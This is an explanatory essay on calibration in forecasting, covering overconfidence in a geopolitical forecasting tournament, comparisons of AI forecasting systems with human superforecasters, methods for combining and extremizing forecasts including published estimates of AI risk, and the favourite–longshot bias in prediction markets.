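Moore and colleagues analysed the first three years of the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, using 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions, such as whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. The volunteers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the tournament. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and volunteers could update their forecasts at any time. The analysis excludes the superforecasters of the second and third years, so its results describe keen, well-educated amateurs (26% had doctorates).

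On average, these volunteers were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time. This gap of 2.1 points (given as 3% in the paper's abstract) is much smaller than the gap for Tetlock's experts.

Much of the gap came from claims of certainty, which made up 7.8% of the forecasts and came true only 84% of the time. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. If every forecast counts equally, the claims of certainty account for about 1.2 points of the 2.1-point gap, and the other 92% of forecasts were less than one point overconfident on average. The recalibration slope could easily fail to reflect this problem, because analysts have to drop or alter claims of certainty before fitting it.

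Very confident forecasts were least accurate soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues compare these forecasts to swinging for a home run in baseball, which suggests that some forecasters were gambling for a place on the leaderboard. The choice of questions may also have contributed, because the organisers tried to exclude events with a chance below 10% or above 90%. If they succeeded, forecasters who claimed certainty on the first day would be wrong at least 10% of the time.

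The small average gap may also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a forecaster always overestimates the chance of change. She gives 60% to some changes that happen 40% of the time, which makes her 20 points overconfident. She gives 40% to other changes that happen 20% of the time. For these, she is 60% confident that nothing will change and right 80% of the time, so she looks 20 points *under*confident. If she makes equal numbers of both forecasts, the average gap is zero. Satopää and colleagues found that people in this same tournament did expect too much change, so this is a realistic worry. A gap of two points is good evidence that these forecasters were not wildly overconfident overall, but weaker evidence that their probabilities needed no correction.

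### Why quizzes give a larger gap

Laboratory studies find a much larger gap between confidence and accuracy than the tournament did, averaging 9 points for the hand-picked quiz questions that Juslin and colleagues reviewed. Easier tournament questions can't explain the difference, because the organisers deliberately chose hard ones. The difference also can't be due to forecasters becoming better informed as deadlines approached, because confidence and accuracy rose together over the life of a question, with confidence slightly ahead throughout.

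The tournament's design may have helped. Forecasters had to assign probabilities to all possible outcomes that added up to 100%, which earlier research had linked to better calibration. They also knew their forecasts would be graded with a proper scoring rule, which gave them more reason to be accurate than people usually have when answering a quiz in a psychology laboratory.

Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that regular feedback mattered too, but their own data give little support for this, since people in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first. Even the forecasters who worked alone and without training had a gap of only about 4 points, so the experiment's two treatments, training and teamwork, don't explain most of the difference from the laboratory. The researchers acknowledge that they can't explain it either.

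They also compare their forecasters with weather forecasters, who are known for good calibration. The volunteers' average Brier score in the last week of each question was 0.14, and the meteorologists' score for next-day rain forecasts was 0.13. This comparison is weak evidence of calibration, because a Brier score also depends on discrimination and on how often the events happen. The calibration curve is better evidence, and it runs close to the diagonal except near 100%.

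Forecasters' self-rated expertise had little relation to their accuracy or calibration. In the second year, they had to say which fifth of the field their expertise put them in on each question, from 1 (least expert) to 5 (most expert). Accurate ratings would have averaged 3, but the average was 2.44. So these forecasters were slightly too sure of their predictions (overprecision) but rated themselves too low relative to others (the opposite of overplacement).

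### An hour of training

The tournament also included a randomised trial. Some forecasters took an online course lasting about an hour before making any forecasts. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several opinions and use statistical models where suitable. It also warned them about both overconfidence and excessive caution, and tested how well they could judge what they knew. Separately, some forecasters worked alone while others joined online teams of about 15, whose members could share evidence and criticise each other's forecasts but didn't have to agree.

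| Group | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by a little over two points for both kinds of forecaster. Roughly two-thirds of that came from lower confidence and the rest from being right slightly more often, so the course mostly improved calibration and did little to help people pick the right outcome. By contrast, working in teams raised the share of correct forecasts by about two points and confidence by about one, presumably because members learned things from each other.

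Training halved overconfidence among people working alone. The effect was statistically clear but small compared with the differences between people, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The benefit was about as large at the end of the forecasting year as at the beginning, which surprised Moore and colleagues. Earlier laboratory programmes, including one with 22 hour-long test sessions, had produced effects that faded and carried over poorly to other tasks.

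The trial can't show whether the course made people doubt their beliefs or just made their answers less erratic. Satopää and colleagues estimated that training mainly reduced noise. That also fits these results, since less random error would lower average confidence and slightly raise accuracy.

These averages are a poor guide to any one person. Among untrained people working alone, the standard deviation of the gap was 9.4 points, so if the gaps followed a bell curve, about a third of these forecasters would have looked underconfident. Part of that spread is luck. The average forecaster answered 65 questions, and with that many, chance alone typically moves the share correct by five or six points. The effect is larger for those who answered fewer. An organiser who sees an eight-point gap after one season should therefore hesitate before telling the forecaster to be more cautious.

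### Learning from a cautious machine

An alternative to a general course on overconfidence is to show people, case by case, how certain a competent judge would be. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested this with the 300 novices who judged images of blood cells. One of the three groups became much less extreme after practising with a cautious AI, and comparing it with the other two shows why.

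All three groups first judged 100 cells, learning the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction each time. It was the same AI for everyone, and it was right about 94% of the time, but each group of 100 people saw a different version of its output:

- its original probabilities, which were too cautious for something so accurate
- the same probabilities after recalibration, which put more than 80% of the images at or beyond 10% or 90%
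- only its verdict, with no probability

When the novices later worked without the AI, the first group's average slope had nearly doubled. The second group's had hardly changed, and the third's had risen by only about 0.05. People learned nothing about calibration from the well-calibrated display. They were already giving answers near 0% or 100% almost half of the time, and so was the AI, whose extreme answers were justified because it was usually right.

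The researchers then checked whether the first group had learned which cells were difficult. They corrected each person's answers using her own slope and intercept, before and after the practice. This correction removes any uniform increase in caution, so any remaining improvement must come from knowing which cells to be certain about. Very little improvement remained, and the other two groups had improved about as much.

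A uniform increase in caution helps only people who start out too extreme. A tournament forecaster with a gap of two points is only slightly too extreme, and a cautious display might well push her into compression. The experiment also used one visual task in a single session, so it offers no evidence about whether the effect lasts or would carry over to forecasts about AI.

The groups that failed to improve had seen the right answer after each of 100 judgements and were still far too extreme. Earlier studies cited in the paper likewise found that neither learning the outcomes nor being scored with a proper scoring rule improves calibration. Feedback about a person's own calibration curve is more specific and may work better, but estimating that curve often takes 100 or more judgements. Few people will ever make 100 forecasts about AI safety that resolve in time for them to learn from the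 results.

### AI forecasters

Language models that search for news and data are now compared with people on the same forecasting questions. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to Epoch AI, it generates the others automatically from databases such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The outcomes are unknown when the forecasts are made, so a model can't have memorised them. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably caught up with the best people.

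Parity here means that the scores are statistically indistinguishable, as explained in the newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has the opposite interest, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. AI forecasters have improved since then, while the human baseline has not changed. The objection is fair, but results from live competitions also suggest parity.

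The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours building it. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and first place in one season is partly luck.

Metaculus has run a more careful comparison six times since 2024, between a team of its strongest human forecasters, called Pros, and a team of leading bots. To score the bots, it divides the probability they gave the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20, so the Pros had typically given the actual outcome about 1.2 times as much probability. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −1.25 for spring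 2026, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, although four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

None of these results shows that the machines are calibrated, because forecasters with the same overall accuracy can differ in calibration. Someone who always puts 80% on one side and is right 80% of the time is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. Someone who always puts 95% on one side and is right 82.5% of the time gets the same score but is 12.5 points overconfident. A bot could also look good by simply repeating a market price, since it would be calibrated whenever the price was. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post about ForecastBench, reports that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the market price they were given.

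Recalibration provides more direct evidence. In *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary of its own and others' research, Metaculus reported that fitting a slope and intercept to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 improved their average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. If the corrected forecasts were calibrated, the typical correction was about 13 percentage points. The bots' calibration error was then larger than Ruth's, which was 0.01.

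It is unclear from the gain whether the bots' forecasts had been too extreme or too close to 50%, since squaring the errors removes their direction. The bots may instead have leaned towards "yes", on a site where about 70% of questions resolve "no". Other evidence is mixed. Among prize-winning bots in autumn 2025, those whose makers had limited how close a forecast could get to 0% or 100% tended to score better, which suggests that some bots were overconfident at the extremes. But AIA Forecaster moves its probabilities away from 50% as a final step, because its designers found that language models hedge towards the middle.

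The same bot might hedge too much on most questions and then give 99% on a few where it has misread the rules or an old news story. A single slope would average the two faults, and correcting with it could make those few worst forecasts even more extreme. It is therefore unclear which fault was more common among the bots that Metaculus recalibrated.

The contests cover a narrow range of questions, which excludes risks such as a 1% chance over several decades. Metaculus Cup forecasts extend about four months ahead, and the ForecastBench questions that have resolved are mostly those with the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out earlier in 2026. The geopolitical tournament's questions generally resolved within a year, and its organisers tried to leave out very unlikely events.

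AI forecasters may also do worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems were significantly worse at these questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Researchers consulted for the post thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions, but expected gradual improvement. Many of the most important AI safety questions are conditional, including the chance of a catastrophe if AI advances rapidly up to 2030.

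## Combining many forecasts into one

A panel's main forecast usually combines its members' forecasts, and combining forecasts that are too extreme can produce one that is too moderate. For example, suppose nine people are predicting an event that initially looks 50% likely. Each finds a separate clue that points the right way two-thirds of the time, so each should say 67% or 33%. Instead, they all say 80% or 20%. All nine show extremity bias, with a recalibration slope of 0.5.

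Suppose six clues point to "yes" and three to "no", so the nine forecasts average 60%. The three "no" clues cancel three of the "yes" clues, and each of the remaining three doubles the odds. The evidence therefore supports odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. With any mix of clues, the average is too close to 50%. When all nine clues point to "yes", each person says 80%, so the average is also 80%, but the clues together support 99.8%.

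### Why averages are too cautious

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) trace the caution of averaged forecasts partly to the limited room for error near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the evidence supports 95%. One forecaster says 95%, and two others make errors of the same size in log odds but in opposite directions, saying 81% and 99%. The mean of the three forecasts is 92%, although the median is still 95%.

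At first Baron and colleagues thought this was the whole explanation. They had found that average forecasts in the US intelligence community's geopolitical tournament scored better after extremizing. Then they found that extremizing improved the median too, which puzzled them because the median should already be about right if as many people err upwards as downwards.

Their second reason is that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. Someone with one strong clue knows she may be missing others that point the opposite way, so she rightly gives a less extreme probability than her clue alone would suggest, and she may be perfectly calibrated. But other members of the group have some of the clues she lacks, so the group can justify more confidence than any one member. A mean or median reflects only the confidence of a typical member.

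*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) shows the size of the effect with a coin that lands heads some unknown fraction of the time, where every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip and estimate the fraction. The arithmetic works as if each had started by seeing one head and one tail, so an expert who then sees a head has in effect seen two heads in three flips and estimates 2/3. If both experts see heads, the average of their estimates is also 2/3, but together they have in effect seen three heads in four flips, which supports 3/4.

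The average is too low because it counts the starting point twice. Adding the two experts' tallies gives four heads in six flips, or 2/3, but this includes the imaginary head and tail once for each expert. Removing one copy leaves three heads in four. Lichtendahl and colleagues attribute the best combination's tendency to be more extreme than the average to this double counting. The correction grows with the number of experts. In the coin example, the average's distance from 1/2 must be multiplied by 1.5 for two experts, 2.5 for ten, and almost 3 for a very large number.

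### The formulas

For *n* forecasts *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the common methods are:

- **Mean:** (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*.
- **Median:** the middle forecast once they are in order, or the mean of the middle two.
- **Geometric mean of odds:** convert each forecast to odds, *o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ). Multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root, *G* = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*). The combined probability is *G* / (1 + *G*).
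- **Extremized log odds:** choose a factor *a* above 1. The combined probability is *G*ᵃ / (1 + *G*ᵃ).

Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging the log odds. Extremizing multiplies that average by *a*. Baron and colleagues instead start from the mean or median probability, *M*, and extremize it with *M*ᵃ / (*M*ᵃ + (1 − *M*)ᵃ). This is the recalibration formula with a slope of *a* and an intercept of 0, applied to a crowd's forecast instead of one person's.

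On ordinary questions, the first three methods usually give similar answers. Forecasts of 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95% have a mean of 69%, a median of 70% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 74%. Doubling the average log odds raises the combined forecast to 89%.

The geometric mean fails if anybody answers 0% or 100%, because one such answer overrides everyone else's. If analysts replace 0% with a small number, the result can depend heavily on whether they choose 1% or 0.01%.

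The order in which analysts average and extremize also matters. Baron and colleagues report, from unpublished data, that extremizing each person's probability and then taking the mean did worse than the other methods they discuss. One problem is that this also strengthens forecasts on the wrong side of 50%. For the nine people above, doubling everyone's log odds and then taking the mean gives 65%, while taking the mean first and then doubling its log odds gives 69%, both still well below 89%.

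### The factors that worked in tournaments

Baron and colleagues looked for the factor that would have given the best Brier score on 80 two-option questions from the tournament's first year. For each question, they split forecasters into halves by self-rated expertise.

| Forecasts combined | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
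| Experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

These are large corrections. A factor of 2.43 turns an average forecast of 70% into 89%. Extremizing improved the score of the experts' mean by 21% and that of the non-experts' mean by 29%, after which the non-experts did better than the experts.

The pattern fits both reasons. The median needs a smaller factor than the mean, as expected if errors near the ends of the scale distort only the mean. Experts need a smaller factor than non-experts, presumably because they think they are missing less of the evidence. In Baron and colleagues' model, the median's factor measures how much people hold back. The expert figure of 1.78 implies that a typical expert reports about 56% of the log odds that the group's evidence supports, compared with 43% for non-experts.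 However, shared error could produce the same numbers, since, as Baron and colleagues note, forecasters whose information tended to point away from the true outcome would also appear to be holding back.

Extremizing will probably help less on new questions than these gains suggest, because Baron and colleagues chose each extremizing factor and measured its benefit on the same questions. They also excluded one question as misleading. The average forecast on that question was on the wrong side of 50%, where extremizing does the most harm.

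The factors are also less certain than they look. Baron and colleagues give an error of 0.05 for the experts' 2.43, but this is only how much the factor typically varied when they removed one question at a time. The jackknife, the usual way to turn that figure into a standard error, would multiply it by about nine. The experts' factor would then be roughly 2.4 ± 0.5, and the non-experts' 3.1 ± 0.8. The difference between the groups may be more certain than those ranges suggest, because both answered the same questions, but 2.43 is too uncertain to apply to other subjects as though it were a constant.

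Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a formula with one adjustable number in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. On forecasts by more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events, it outperformed several widely used methods. According to a summary in *Aggregating forecasts*, the formula extremizes the geometric mean of odds, and the estimated best factor was between 1.161 and 3.921. For an average of 70%, these factors give results from 73% to 97%, a wide but usable range. For an average of 1%, they give results from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 67 million, so the estimate provides almost no guidance about how far to extremize a small risk.

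### When extremizing does harm

The case for extremizing depends on forecasters having different evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket that holds one fair coin and one with two heads. One coin is picked at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads, so each should say there is a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If they watched the same flip, the right combined forecast is still 2/3. If they watched separate flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right combined forecast is 4/5. Someone who knows only that both forecasts are 2/3 can't tell which answer is right.

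The best factor for the nine exaggerators' average log odds depends heavily on whether they have the same evidence. If they have nine separate clues, the best factor is 4.5, which makes the combined forecast more extreme. If they have all seen the same clue, the best factor is 0.5, which moves the forecast towards 50%. For example, if they all say 80%, the right answer is 67%. They exaggerate by the same amount in both cases.

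Two experts each see two flips of the earlier coin, whose fraction of heads is unknown. Ana sees two heads and says 75%. Ben sees a head and a tail and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%. If all four flips were different, the experts have seen three heads and one tail, which supports 67%, so the average needs extremizing. But if the experts share some of their evidence, the average can be too extreme even when every forecaster is calibrated, as Lichtendahl and colleagues point out.

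Now suppose that one of the flips was public and both experts saw it. It must have been a head, because Ana saw only heads, so Ben's private flip was the tail. Together they saw two heads and one tail, which supports 60%. The average is too high because it counts the public head twice. Lichtendahl and colleagues call the right adjustment anti-extremizing, which means making the combined forecast less extreme than the average. In one of their models, where the evidence consists of measurements that follow a bell curve, anti-extremizing is sometimes correct even if the experts share only their starting point.

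Forecasters of AI risk read many of the same papers, follow the same benchmark results and often know each other's published estimates. A hundred of their forecasts may therefore contain only slightly more evidence than ten, which is a strong argument against using a factor fitted to a more varied group.

Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a factor that would be safe to use without knowing how much information the experts share. They measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieves, where 0% is no better than the starting estimate and 100% uses everything the experts know. They assumed that the evidence is divided among the experts in the way that hurts the method most.

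No method of combining forecasts works well for every possible way information could be divided among the experts. Suppose two experts each see one of two coin flips, and the event happens if the flips differ. Each expert has to say 50%, although together they know the answer for certain. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming, roughly, that each extra expert adds less when more is already known. Under this assumption, the best extremizing factor they find is about 1.29 for two experts, and it rises towards 1.73 as the group grows. With two experts, extremizing guarantees 76% of the possible improvement, compared with 71% for a plain average. With seven, extremizing guarantees 31%, compared with 25%.

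These modest factors are a compromise between the large factor that is best for groups with separate evidence and the factor of 1 that is best for groups with identical evidence. They also don't transfer directly to log odds, because Neyman and Roughgarden study estimates of quantities such as economic growth and move the average away from the starting estimate. If the starting estimate were 50%, applying a factor of 1.73 to an average probability of 90% would give 119%.

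Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee also requires the organiser to know the experts' starting estimate. They prove that without it, no method can do much better than a plain average. Nobody knows the starting estimate for forecasts of AI catastrophe, so this result favours leaving the average unadjusted.

Extremizing can also magnify errors that the whole panel shares. Suppose a panel underestimates AI progress and gives an average of 30% to a milestone that the evidence puts at 60%. Doubling the log odds would lower the forecast to 16%. Past scores may not reveal this risk. If most of last year's questions depended on one trend and the panel happened to judge it correctly, a high extremizing factor would have scored very well. The same factor would make the forecasts much worse in a year when the panel misjudged the trend.

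Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best factor was below 1, and they presume that the original judgements in those cases were much too extreme. Han and Budescu, in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, found something similar in about 30,000 forecasts that professional forecasters gave the European Central Bank between 2001 and 2017. They calculated the best factor for each forecast in hindsight. The median factor was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for economic growth and 0.73 for unemployment. These are individual forecasts, and each factor depends on a single outcome, so the results aren't evidence that the *average* forecast was too extreme. They do show that a rule for adjusting a crowd's average forecast can be a bad rule for adjusting individual forecasts.

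### What the method does to a figure for AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute once brought together a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics, whose median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. These two numbers give very different results under different methods:

| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean (also the median, with only two forecasts) | 10% |
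| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |
| Log odds doubled, measured from 50% | 0.03% |
| Log odds doubled, measured from 5% | 0.6% |
| Log odds doubled, measured from 1% | 2.9% |

The highest figure is more than 300 times the lowest, although all the figures come from the same forecasts. The last three rows use the same extremizing factor and differ only in the pivot, which determines whether extremizing raises or lowers the 1.7%.

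The methods make different assumptions about why the groups disagree. If one group is right and the other wrong, and each is equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is the mean, 10%. If both groups are interpreting the same evidence, and their errors are about equally large in log odds, the geometric mean is a better guide. Doubling the log odds is appropriate if both groups began at 50% and then found entirely separate evidence. But the groups spent weeks arguing over the same material, so the resulting 0.03% is the hardest figure to defend.

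It is harder to choose between the mean, 10%, and the geometric mean, 1.7%. The mean barely depends on how sceptical the sceptics are. If they said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the mean would still be 10%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. This sensitivity is an advantage in one respect, because the difference between 1 in 800 and one in a million is a real disagreement. But answers about tiny probabilities can change enormously with the answer format and the examples shown, as the public's estimates of extinction risk did, and the geometric mean passes much of that instability on to the combined figure. The mean is also safer for planners who would regret ignoring a 20% risk far more than preparing for a 0.12% one, but it is better to make that argument openly when deciding what to do than to build it into the forecast.

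The median avoids both problems in a large panel whose members roughly agree, but in a divided panel it can shift sharply when a few people change their forecasts. Suppose that 51 people say 1% and 49 say 30%. The median is 1%. If two people switch from 1% to 30%, the median jumps to 30%, while the mean rises only from 15.2% to 15.8%. Reporting that the median forecast had risen thirtyfold would be accurate but very misleading, because only two of the 100 people changed their forecasts.

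In 2022, eleven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the probability that misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with people's) would take over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest, took the geometric mean of the other nine members' odds and published a figure of 25%. The forecast is now old, but because the group was open about its method, readers can check some of its choices.

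Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts made little difference. The combined forecast is 25% without them and about 27% with them, because one was very low and the other very high, so they largely offset each other. Trimming mainly protects against a stray answer. If the highest forecast had been 99.9% instead of 91.5%, the untrimmed figure would have been 36%, and the trimmed one would still have been 25%. But trimming also discards the forecast of someone who is far from the others because she knows more.

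Samotsvety did not extremize its 25% forecast. Doubling the log odds would have lowered it to 10%. The group had good reason not to do this, since its members shared much of their evidence. Most had read or at least skimmed the same long report on AI risk and had discussed it section by section over several meetings.

The choice of members affected the estimate more than the trimming did. Samotsvety's estimate was 25% for the whole group, but 14% for the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, before they joined. If the group trimmed the 14% figure in the same way, it depends on only three people's answers, but it still shows readers that the estimates differed with members' backgrounds.

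Anyone who publishes a combined figure for AI risk should therefore include the method and the spread of answers. The description of the method should cover any trimming, how answers of 0% and 100% were handled, and the factor and pivot of any extremizing. A note on what the forecasters had read and whether they had seen each other's answers would help readers judge how much evidence they shared. Ideally, the organisers would release every individual forecast without names. Samotsvety published only the range and the combined figures, so outsiders can't calculate the plain mean of its members' answers.

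Reporting several combined figures could let readers pick whichever they like best. Organisers can reduce that risk by naming one method as the headline before they collect any forecasts, and reporting the others alongside it. A single figure can hide disagreement within the panel. For example, a combined 10% could come from a panel whose members all say 10%, or from one split evenly between 20% and 0.12%. A planner can use the first panel's agreed estimate, but if the panel is split, the planner's money may be better spent on finding out who is right.

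## Reading prediction-market prices as probabilities

Contracts on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket usually pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a contract costs 20 cents, journalists often report a market probability of 20%. The price is a fair first guess, but many prices are too close to 50%, which is the opposite of an overconfident expert's error. Prices for events several years away can be especially misleading.

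### From a price to a probability

Suppose Ruth thinks an event has a 30% chance, and a "Yes" contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 20 cents. She expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so she buys. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% can buy "No" for 80 cents and also expect to make 10 cents. Bets on Yes push its price up and bets on No push it down, so the price settles somewhere among the traders' beliefs.

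The price in a prediction market depends on how people bet. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, reviews two results. Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed that if traders are cautious enough to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price equals their average belief, weighted by how much money each has. Manski showed that if traders care only about expected profit, the price reveals much less about the average belief.

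Suppose all traders stake all their money and Yes settles at 70 cents. Each Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so traders spend $30 on No for every $70 they spend on Yes. This means 70% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 70%. The average belief of all traders, weighted by money, could be anywhere from 49% to 91%. It would be near 49% if the Yes buyers were just above 70% and everyone else said 0%, and near 91% if the Yes buyers were certain and everyone else was just below 70%.

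### The favourite–longshot bias

A price can be calibrated even if it differs from the average belief, so calibration has to be checked against how often the events happen. On a calibration curve for a market with the favourite–longshot bias, cheap contracts lie below the diagonal and expensive ones above it. For example, contracts costing 10 cents might pay out 6% of the time and contracts costing 90 cents might pay out 94% of the time, which gives a recalibration slope of about 1.25.

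Prices compressed towards 50% show the opposite of extremity bias, so a reader has to correct them by moving them away from 50%, as with many averaged forecasts. Some betting markets have the reverse pattern, with favourites too expensive. Moshrefi (2026) reports in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* that earlier researchers found this reverse pattern in baseball and ice hockey.

Economists usually measure the bias by bettors' returns, which can make small pricing errors look large. A 5-cent contract that wins 4% of the time and a 95-cent contract that wins 96% of the time are both mispriced by one percentage point, but buyers of the first lose 20% of their money, while buyers of the second earn about 1%.

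### Rival explanations

One explanation is that some bettors enjoy risk. They know that a longshot is a poor bet on average but like the small chance of a big win, as people do with lottery tickets. Another is that bettors misjudge probabilities, treating a 1% chance as if it were 3%.

Differing beliefs can produce the bias even if no trader likes risk and traders are right on average. Suppose the true chance is 90% and traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 80% and 100%. If each trader bets everything on the side with the higher expected profit, the price of Yes will be 83 cents, because five-sixths of them think the chance is higher than that. If the true chance is 10% and beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, the price will be 17 cents.

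Costs can also stop people from correcting a wrong price. Kalshi's published trading fee, as Le reports it, is 7% of *p*(1 − *p*) dollars per contract, rounded up. Before rounding, that is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents and about 0.3 cents at a price of 5 cents. A trader has no reason to bet against a 5-cent longshot overpriced by less than the fee, but the fee is too small to explain a large error. Locking up money until the contract settles can cost far more than the fee if settlement is years away.

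### Evidence from Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed about 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They counted purchases below 10 cents as longshots and those at 90 cents or more as favourites. For every settled contract, they calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it to the end.

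| How they averaged | Longshots | 95% interval | Favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

The longshot result changes sign because Polymarket groups related contracts into events. A presidential election is one event, with a separate contract for each candidate. Longshot returns tended to be worse in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most spending on longshots. The first row is most relevant for interpreting a randomly chosen contract, but the last row shows that longshots were not overpriced in the average event.

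In percentage points, the longshot errors were very small. Longshots cost an average of 1.17 cents, counting every contract bought, and about 0.9% of them won. The errors were much larger in the middle of the price range. Contracts costing 35 to 40 cents won about 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those costing 60 to 65 cents won about 7 points more often. This fits poorly with the idea that people mainly misjudge very small and very large probabilities.

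Love of risk doesn't explain the losses well either. The 10% of accounts that had most favoured longshots in the past made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value, so a taste for longshots does seem to persist. But these accounts lost 22% on their longshots, close to the 20% that other accounts lost. Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because all five experience groups, including the most experienced, lost money on longshots.

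Fees had no consistent effect. When contracts were weighted equally, longshots lost 5% in markets without reported fees and 13% in markets with them, but when contracts were weighted by dollars, longshots lost more in the markets without reported fees. Longshot losses were also no smaller in events where a trader could use the same money to back sales of several contracts. This is some evidence against the explanation that locked-up money causes the bias, although it compares different events and doesn't separate long waits from short ones. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe did not test whether differing beliefs cause the bias, but their results are consistent with that explanation.

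### Opposite errors that cancel out

Le analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. He estimated separate recalibration slopes by subject, time to settlement and size of trade. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

| Subject | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
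| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon. A 70-cent political contract a week before settlement corresponds to a probability of about 83%, using a slope of 1.83 and no intercept. Political slopes on Polymarket were also high, averaging 1.45. Weather prices close to settlement had extremity bias. The individual slopes are rough, since Le estimates that about half of the variation among slopes for different subjects, horizons and trade sizes is noise.

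Pooling topics can hide these errors. When Le fitted curves without assuming a straight line, Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents won about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. A pool with equal numbers of each would win about 79% of the time, so the price would look nearly right despite being about 14 percentage points too low for politics.

Errors can cancel out even within one subject. Between one and three hours before settlement, the slope for all political markets was 0.93, which suggests slightly extreme prices. But contracts about the Electoral College had a slope of 1.81, while those about the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, meaning that higher prices went with less likely outcomes. The Biden contracts made up only 3.6% of the trades, while contracts about the Trump administration made up 63% and had a slope of 1.08.

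In Kalshi's political markets, prices were less well calibrated for large trades than for small ones, even though people with good information have more reason to bet heavily. The slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. The difference remained after Le accounted for the fact that trades on the same event share a result. On Polymarket the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance, so the Kalshi result isn't a reason to ignore large political trades in general.

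In weather markets, the bias in prices depends heavily on timing. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied 2,189 events in which people bet on a city's highest temperature for the day. Two days before the usual daily peak, prices were slightly compressed, with cheap contracts overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points. Six hours before the peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied.

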